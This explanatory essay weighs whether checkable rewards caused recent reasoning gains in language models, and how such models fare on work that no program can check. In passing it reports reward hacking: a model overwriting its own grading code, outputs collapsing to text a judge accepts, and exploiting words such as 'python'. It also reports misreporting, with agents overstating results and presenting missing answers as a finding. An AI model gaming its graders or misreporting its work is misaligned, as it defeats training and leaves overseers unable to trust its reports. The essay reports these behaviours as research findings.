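| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

This result, which suggests that correctness hardly matters, did not carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B gained only from rewards for correct answers, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with uninformative rewards. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed scores on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

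It is surprising that random rewards can improve a model, because in GRPO they cancel out on average. Every answer is as likely to gain as to lose. Shao and colleagues trace the remaining effect to clipping, which limits how far an update can usefully move a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 20 per cent either side of the old value. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. Beyond that, rewards no longer affect it but penalties do, so it tends to fall back. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08. It can cross only the lower limit, below which penalties stop working and rewards push it back up. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already favours. When the researchers switched clipping off, performance under random rewards rose or fell by chance.

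Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no means of running the code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by more than half.

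The team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least raise scores more than better prompting alone does. Training with random rewards beat the irrelevant prompt by only two points, while training with rewards for correct answers beat it by nearly ten.

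Rewarding correct answers also changed the model differently. Its use of code rose at first, then fell as its reasoning in plain language improved. The model still improved when the researchers rewarded only correct answers that contained no Python. In the February 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

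### Had the model seen the test?

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, describes a test in which researchers showed models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. If training only makes a model more likely to give an answer it has memorised, almost any reward might have that effect.

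*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. It improved steadily with correct rewards. Training was unstable with random or incorrect rewards, and performance soon collapsed with inverted ones. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that a correct grader matters, because it rules out memorisation, the main alternative explanation, while keeping the model and problems the same. However, arithmetic is a narrow skill, and the result doesn't show how much of the gain on older benchmarks came from memorisation.

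*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorized answers inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

Memory may not fully explain the gains either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) sets out the conflicting findings, including experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. One of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review finds gains on some non-Qwen models, considers the clipping effect too small to explain them, and attributes them to the strength of the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) complicates that explanation with two checkpoints of OLMo-2 that were trained on exactly the same answers and random rewards but had different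 outcomes. A stronger model may happen to have more of its good answers rewarded, but that can't explain a difference between two models that learned from the same answers.

The mechanism is still in dispute, but an old benchmark and a well-prepared model can make almost any reward look useful. This weakens much of the evidence on whether the checkable reward caused the gains, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

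### Training without an answer key

A model's own answers carry some information, unlike a coin toss. In majority-vote training, the developer samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that match it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent.

At the start of training in that study, the majority answer was right for only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of the individual rewards were right, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and three of them agree, the method wrongly rewards those three but correctly gives the other five nothing.

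He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, asked how long this can go on. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a standard set of mathematics problems, once with true answers and once with majority votes. Early in training, using majority votes matched or beat using true answers on three tests. After that, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers also adjusted four settings for each of five label-free rewards, some of which were based on the model's confidence instead of its agreement with itself. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

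Their analysis explains why. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β set the penalty for drifting, as in GRPO. A full update changes p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 goes to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so it raises the probability of whichever answer was most likely at the start. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, the model's main answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

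A little outside checking can make a large difference. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers required the majority answer to pass a proof checker, and the resulting models scored about as well as models trained on true answers (one model averaged 35.40 per cent, against 35.56). In another, using true labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they labelled a random fifth.

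A model may therefore not need an outside check for the first few hundred steps, when it is mostly becoming more consistent, but still need one for a long run. R1-Zero trained for about ten times as many steps as He and colleagues' most stable label-free run. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero is a far larger model, but it suggests that DeepSeek could not have got the same result by letting the model vote on its own answers.

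### How much grading error can training tolerate?

Real graders make mistakes too. Programs that check mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. Repairing such errors in one experiment raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent, so the flawed grader had lowered it by less than three points.

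A short calculation shows why the cost can be so small. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so what matters is the difference between the two:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect grader has J = 1. If the grader misjudges a random 40 per cent of right answers and a random 40 per cent of wrong ones, J is only 0.2, but right answers still get a higher reward on average, so the model should learn the same thing more slowly. At 50 per cent, J is zero and the grades contain no information. Above 50 per cent, wrong answers get a higher reward on average than right ones.

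This holds only if the errors are random. The table gives results from experiments that Gupta and Joshi review.

| Error in the grading | Score with accurate grading | Score with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversal of the rewards for 40% of questions | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| The model's own wrong answers used as the answer key throughout | – | 9.8 points lower |
| Acceptance of any answer that opens with "Certainly" | 85.6% | 64.3% |
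| Acceptance of any answer that contains "python" | 85.6% | 0.6% |

The last two rows come from controlled arithmetic tasks. A model can learn to write a particular word that triggers an error, but it can't learn to cause a random one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varies how often the word "python" earns the reward. When it did so 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally, probably because the word then earned less reward on average than solving problems the model usually gets right.

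Random errors are sometimes harmful. A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30 per cent of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In an April 2026 study of code training, rewards stayed within about a point of the error-free level with up to 20 per cent random noise. But according to Gupta and Joshi, reversing a tenth of the rewards answer by answer, rather than for all the answers to a question at once, led to a drop of 3.0 to 4.7 points.

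*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, looks at natural errors. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with other language models grading the answers against written criteria. Three expensive models then judged the results. Grading with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model, cut the estimated cost by 98.8 per cent compared with the expensive judges. Models trained with it scored on average one point below those trained with the best grader tested.

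The graders that agreed most with the expensive judges did not always produce the best models. On one set of medical questions, a model scored 0.46 after training with one grader and 0.37 with another that agreed more closely with the judges. Yet a very weak grader left the smallest model worse than before training, and so did using Qwen3 8B to grade its own training. Plesner and colleagues don't say how much grader error is tolerable or which errors cause the harm, and they didn't specifically test whether models learned to exploit their graders. "Good enough" therefore applies to these runs of about 100 steps, and it would be risky to assume the same of a run a hundred times longer.

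This qualifies the case for checkable rewards, because a reward's accuracy matters less than one might expect and its resistance to tricks matters a great deal. With one flawed model judge, 94 per cent of a model's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Comparing a number with an answer key gives a model fewer ways to cheat like this, but models can cheat grading programs too. When researchers let a small model overwrite the code that graded it, the model cheated in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems.

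### What if the base model gets more attempts?

Training with a correct grader can improve a model without teaching it to do anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256 is 92 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). If training only makes rare successes common, the base model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's as k grows.

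With enough attempts, the base model caught up with the trained model and then overtook it. This happened in mathematics, code and questions about images, with models of several sizes from two families. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could.

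Guessing is unlikely to explain the base model's correct answers, although a numerical answer may come up by luck in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly. Guessing is also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

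They conclude that training with checkable rewards made existing lines of reasoning more likely and crowded out some others. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. Even with the best one, pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so by this measure the training fell far short of using everything the base model could do.

Their runs were small by the standards of the leading developers. The code model, for example, was trained for 832 steps, and they left open whether much more training would take a model past its base. According to another analysis by Epoch AI, OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, probably counting only the reasoning training, and accuracy on AIME kept rising as training increased. This doesn't settle the argument with Yue and colleagues, because accuracy in a single attempt can rise while the range of solvable problems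 stays the same.

Two papers reply more directly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. In the arithmetic experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past the score it had previously reached with the best of 16 attempts. Sixteen is few, though, because Yue and colleagues often found that the base model needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained one.

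Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. A base model that solves a problem once in a million tries has about a 0.1 per cent chance of solving it in 1,024 tries. If training made it succeed half the time, most people would say it had learned something, even though the solution was always possible in principle. Training can't make that jump directly, because successes would be too rare to reward. The model would have to work up through easier problems, as in a curriculum. Iterated amplification similarly builds from simple questions to hard ones.

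### Learning from worked solutions

Models can also learn to reason by imitation. Yue and colleagues tested a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Unlike reinforcement learning in their experiments, imitation had widened the range of problems the model could solve.

A model that first learns by imitating high-quality reasoning may need very little reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was first trained to imitate such reasoning, much of it written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Its reinforcement learning then lasted only 90 steps. At each step it produced eight answers to each of 64 problems, for a total of 46,080 answers. R1-Zero learned from more than a hundred times as many, yet Phi-4-reasoning still achieved impressive benchmark scores.

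Copying a stronger model does not always work so well. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) reports experiments in which models imitated ChatGPT, and people rated their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's about 70 per cent of the time. But more imitation data did not close the remaining gap, and the models became worse at factual questions. They had picked up the style of ChatGPT's answers more readily than the knowledge. Using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

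So not every reasoning model needs a checkable reward in its training. But this is weaker evidence that the reward didn't cause the gains than it first appears, because a grader may have helped produce the worked solutions the model learns from. DeepSeek, for example, kept only R1's correct solutions for other models to imitate, so those models benefited indirectly from the grader.

### Better training or more time to think?

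Reasoning models also write far more before they answer, which would help somewhat even if training had taught them nothing else. Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of this extra writing from the other effects of training.

The researchers estimated how scores rise with pretraining compute, the computation used to teach a model to predict text. They used this to work out how much more pretraining compute a conventional model would have needed to match a reasoning model. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Across a few mathematics and science benchmarks, the central estimate was around ten times, with individual results ranging from one to 100 times.

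To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, Epoch AI compared two of Anthropic's models. It assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and tested the newer model with extended thinking off and on. Training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally to the gain. Because the two factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

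This split between training and longer thinking is only approximate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so some of the gain attributed to training may come from longer answers. Anthropic may also have improved the model in other ways. R1-Zero learned to write longer answers during training on checkable rewards, so some of the benefit of longer thinking may also be due to the reward.

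Extra thinking can help without this kind of training. Snell gave a Google model more computation when answering. The model used it to revise its answers or to search among possible steps, guided by a model trained to judge them. With the same total computation, it could beat a model about 14 times larger on easy questions, but the larger model usually did better on harder ones. More thinking time can therefore partly substitute for a better model, but it helps little on problems well beyond the model's ability.

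### What survives of the claim

The claim that checkable rewards taught models fundamentally new skills has the weakest support. Correct rewards improved performance on new arithmetic problems when random rewards could not, but experiments that allowed many attempts mostly found that the base model already had the skill. Those experiments used open models that are now old, and they can't rule out that much longer training builds new skills from existing ones.

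The claim that the reward selected existing skills fits the evidence better. It explains why the base model catches up when given enough attempts, and why a model with a useful habit, such as Qwen's habit of writing code, can gain from rewards that contain no information. It also explains why the same reward affected model families so differently.

Selection alone does not explain why the gains came so quickly. The price of grading also matters. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on R1's reinforcement learning, roughly a fifth of the cost of pretraining its base model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". Because spending started so low, OpenAI could give o3 ten times as much training as o1 and release it four months later. If experts had done the grading, the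 cost of paying them would also have grown tenfold.

Checkable rewards are easy to produce, but that alone was not enough, because majority votes are easy to produce too and they stop working. It is still reasonable to claim that checkable rewards made it practical to select good reasoning over very long training runs, with an outside check to stop the model from drifting into confident mistakes. That is a large causal role, but much of the credit belongs to pretraining, which supplied most of the skills, and to the extra time that models now spend thinking.

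## How well do the same models do on work no program can check?

They do worse, although they are improving quickly. By spring 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) could sometimes do months' worth of programming when tests showed them what was still wrong. In November, Epoch AI graded six models on its own office work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for work without a checker, so the case for it depends partly on how far skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to such work.

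### Two forecasts from 2025

In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that reasoning models would become superhuman at a narrow class of "pure reasoning tasks". For these tasks, the models' training text contains plenty of relevant material, and a program or a reliable model can easily check solutions. Epoch AI gave about a 3 in 5 chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI would be able to prove or disprove arbitrary mathematical statements more reliably than any human mathematician, with 30 days for each statement.

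That half of the forecast has held up well so far. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The count doesn't settle whether the forecast is right as worded, because famous problems are not a fair sample of all mathematical statements. A year remains before the deadline.

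Epoch AI expected most economically valuable work to lag behind. Its example was video editing, where a model can read how to operate the software, but what makes a cut look right isn't written down, and a person has to spend time judging each decision. It also doubted that reasoning models would automate all of AI research within a few years. So far most of this work has lagged as expected, though some of it is now catching up fast.

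Epoch AI's forecast did less well where it extended reasoning tasks to include work that has no formal check but is of "evident" quality. Its example was Paul Grice's 1975 paper on conversation, which philosophers widely regard as strong although nobody can verify it like a proof. It therefore thought that models might improve greatly at legal writing and theoretical science. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models score philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they fell short of human performance, so models may not yet recognize quality that is evident to a trained reader.

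Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asked where else developers could grade answers automatically, and how much improvement in graded areas would carry over to other work. She also distinguished having a right answer from being easy to check, which people often confuse. Whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. Anyone can check whether a poem meets strict constraints, even though there is no single right poem.

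Toner's best guess was that developers would find ways to automatically grade work in a few more fields, which make up a small share of what people want AI to do. She guessed that the skills models learned there would then spread far enough that hundreds or thousands of hand-made examples per field would cover much of the rest.

This guess is hard to check because developers rarely say what they trained on. OpenAI's web research tool, Deep Research, was already an example in 2025. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, but Toner couldn't tell whether the company had found a way to grade such tasks at scale or whether, after training in mathematics and code, the model needed only a little practice at browsing. The same uncertainty applies to most of the improvements that follow.

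### Longer tasks when there is something to check against

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

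Horizons differ widely even among software tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Redwood Research estimated in spring 2026 that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Redwood had expected a factor of about four, and now thought well over 100 was plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it estimated that horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's.

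The difference is easier to see in hours. A summary of METR's work, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, a horizon of about 12 hours. Applied to this horizon, Redwood's factors imply the following.

| Kind of task | Length relative to METR's tasks | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software work that needs few new ideas | 20 times | 240 hours, or six working weeks |
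| METR's tasks | 1 | 12 hours |
| Tasks picked at random inside AI companies | one half to one third | 4 to 6 hours |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40 to 60. These are one researcher's estimates, based partly on trials with agents. In two very large software projects, each of which would take people 3 to 30 years, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work after a person spent an hour or two writing guidance. On an AI research task to improve something already well optimised, the same setup made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. The agents kept adjusting details and were poor at deciding which ideas were worth testing.

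Horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 20-fold gap is large enough to survive such an error, but a twofold or threefold gap may not be.

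A task that takes a person ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

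### Why checks help twice

Redwood attributes the factor of 20 to checks that are easy to run, which help at two stages. During training, they let a developer reward good attempts. Once the model is at work, they let an agent write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat for as long as someone pays for the computation. A bad early decision rarely ruins the work because a later test exposes it.

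A made-up example shows how powerful the second effect can be. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2 per cent of its steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. If it corrects none of them, it completes a 50-step task 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Now suppose that tests reveal 19 of every 20 mistakes and the agent repairs each one it finds. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then contain a lasting mistake. Without becoming more skilled, the agent now completes a task 20 times as long, with 1,000 steps, 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

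Tests find some kinds of mistake far more easily than others. Redwood notes that agents do best when they can improve a program a piece at a time, and worse on software that runs many processes at once or relies on clever algorithms, because such programs are harder to build in small steps.

Developers can grade some tasks in training that an agent can't easily check while it works. Redwood thinks performance falls much further when an agent loses the ability to check its own work than when developers then lose the ability to grade it too. If so, much of the difference between programming and open-ended work in 2026 comes from whether agents can check their work as they go, and only part of it from RLVR.

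Unreliable work is more useful when people can check it quickly. If half of a model's programs fail but each takes only a minute to test, a person can find and discard the bad ones. But if five of ten legal analyses are wrong, the reader has to redo much of the reasoning to find out which five, so a model needs a far higher success rate on such work before it saves any time.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

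The gap also appears within programming when people review code that has passed automated tests. SWE-bench accepts a solution to a real programming issue if it passes the tests. METR showed solutions that had passed to maintainers of such projects, who rejected half of them, mainly for poor code quality and for ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. If the same proportion holds for an agent that passes the tests on 80 per cent of issues, its work is acceptable on 40 per cent.

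The result dates from no later than April 2026, so it describes older models, but the reason for it still applies. Tests measure whether a program behaves correctly. Maintainers also have to read and change the code for years, and rewarding a model for passing tests doesn't teach it to make that easier. Redwood saw the same weakness in its large projects, where the agents produced months of useful work in low-quality code.

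In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real paid work, which usually involves other people and goals that no algorithm can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole.

AI companies' records of their own work show uneven results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models efficiently. One possible reason for these failures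 is the cost of testing. Redwood points out that optimising a full-scale training run is hard to verify because testing a change requires an expensive experiment, and the same may be true of some inference work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a much larger difference than Redwood, which in the spring had put it at a factor of two or three for a success rate of 50 per cent. Naam uses benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that models should complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and he finds that the difference is growing.

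The two calculations differ in success rate, date and method, and Naam's starts from a horizon predicted from an index rather than a measured one. OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent is a rough check on both. If agents complete slightly under half of tasks lasting two to four hours, their horizon on that work is around three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The models may differ, so a ninth is only a rough guide, but it falls between the two estimates.

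### Research, graphics and other open-ended work

Epoch AI's staff tasks are a hard test because the group holds models to the same standard as people. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. A score of 100 would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up a pattern from examples or using judgement.

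Two models failed even though their outputs were complete and would have passed a program that checked only whether the files were in order. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a crowded graphic, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

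A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six recent models. None reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the six models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which weakens the hope that models can supply the missing judgement themselves.

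Inventing new methods seems to be a separate difficulty. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to devise a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still fell short of it.

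That task had a measurable result, so the lack of a checker can't explain the failure. Redwood treats the need for new ideas as a separate dimension, because an agent can run tests all day without finding the right idea. The experiments were also expensive, which limited how often the agent could try. So the lack of a checker can't fully explain why models fail at research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, though engineering was evidently not what held the agents back.

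METR found a similar weakness when it had models design new evaluations, a task close to its own staff's daily work. The staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that fully understanding the problem would take much more work.

### Signs that the gap is closing

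The largest recent improvement is on work that people judge. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent succeeds on a project if its work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent at the time succeeded on 6 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 per cent.

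This is hard to reconcile with the view that progress stops where programs can't grade the work. But the agents' judgement may not have improved as much as their scores. Over a third of the early failures were incomplete or malformed deliverables, faults that a simple program could often detect. Another 45.6 per cent were work that fell below professional standard. An agent could raise its score a good deal by learning to finish the job and save the right files, and those skills might carry over easily from training on software.

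*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests judgement more directly by separating the choice of experiments from the work of running them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the same coding agent always ran the experiments, while either a model or a human expert designed them and drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

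In the spring, Redwood wrote that using expensive resources more efficiently than top human experts would require research taste as good as theirs, and that this seemed "at least several years away" at the current rate. TasteVal suggests that models got there within months on at least some tasks. This only partly contradicts the forecast, because efficiency can be measured only when an experiment has a measurable result, and someone else had already chosen the question. Models may be learning to choose the next experiment long before they can tell which questions are worth asking.

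Kinniment and colleagues also report improvement on tasks that are hard to score. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Models may still be improving at a different rate on hard-to-score tasks than on those a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up in the same way. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

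Redwood suspects that taste improves more slowly because it comes mainly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and pretraining advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, a model trained heavily on code would learn good coding habits without becoming a better editor. Redwood also expected unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026, so taste may start to improve faster.

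### Does training in mathematics and code carry over?

Mathematics training may not be the cause of better scores on freelance work, because developers may also have trained the models on similar projects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, training models on one subject and testing them on others. They first compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that, for most of those with strong mathematics scores, the gains had not carried over to other fields.

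To find out why, they trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating worked solutions. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other fields. Those trained by imitation often lost general abilities, and their internal representations and choice of words drifted much further from the original model's. Yue and colleagues found that imitation widened the range of mathematics problems a model could solve, so imitation may teach a model more than reinforcement learning does within a subject but carry over less well to other subjects.

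Cheng, Hao and colleagues studied six kinds of reasoning in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Training on other subjects readily improved the model's mathematics, code and science, but its performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved meaningfully only when it practised those tasks. They link the difference to pretraining, which contains far more mathematics, code and science. This fits the evidence that checkable rewards mostly strengthen skills a model already has, so that practice in one subject can bring out a skill in another only if the model learned that skill in pretraining.

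Toner gives plausible examples of skills that could transfer to work no program can check. A model that learns in mathematics to notice a mistake and go back could do the same in a legal argument, and breaking a problem into pieces is useful almost anywhere. Even before reasoning models, researchers had found that models trained on code consistently beat text models at reasoning, including on problems posed in ordinary language.

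The controlled experiments mainly measured transfer to other tasks with gradable answers, so they are better evidence about transfer between subjects than about transfer from checkable work to work that needs judgement. Epoch AI's staff tasks offer a less controlled but more direct comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but Hong found that they averaged 65 and 82 per cent on office work. If benchmark skill simply carried over, these two models should do about equally well on office work. Something else in their training must account for much of the difference.

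### Progress that a pass mark hides

Progress on open-ended work may also look slow partly because of how people measure it. Someone who asks a model for a research plan usually judges it by whether it is usable. If the plans improve with each new model but remain unusable for years, people who judge them this way will see no progress until the plans become usable, and the improvement will then seem sudden.

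One researcher tested this by asking 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The judge is a small network that has to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. A correct program has to train the judge and then use a tree search to choose the debaters' moves.

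The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met. The original GPT-3 family produced almost nothing usable. GPT-3.5 defined a sensible digit classifier but made conceptual mistakes elsewhere, and GPT-4 Turbo often left the hard parts as empty placeholders. In one of its three attempts, o1 built a genuine search. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that gave the opposing debaters the same objective.

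Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, and all three succeeded by GPT-5.6. The ability appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail measure, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, three years before the overall result changed.

Simple arithmetic produces the same pattern. If a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently and with the same probability, its chance of meeting all of them is that probability raised to the 14th power.

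| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

Going from 50 to 80 per cent on each requirement is a large improvement, but someone who looked only at finished programs would see almost none of it. Most of the visible change comes after 90 per cent. Real requirements depend on each other (a program with no working search can't play the game correctly), but the same kind of delay should appear wherever many parts must all be right at once.

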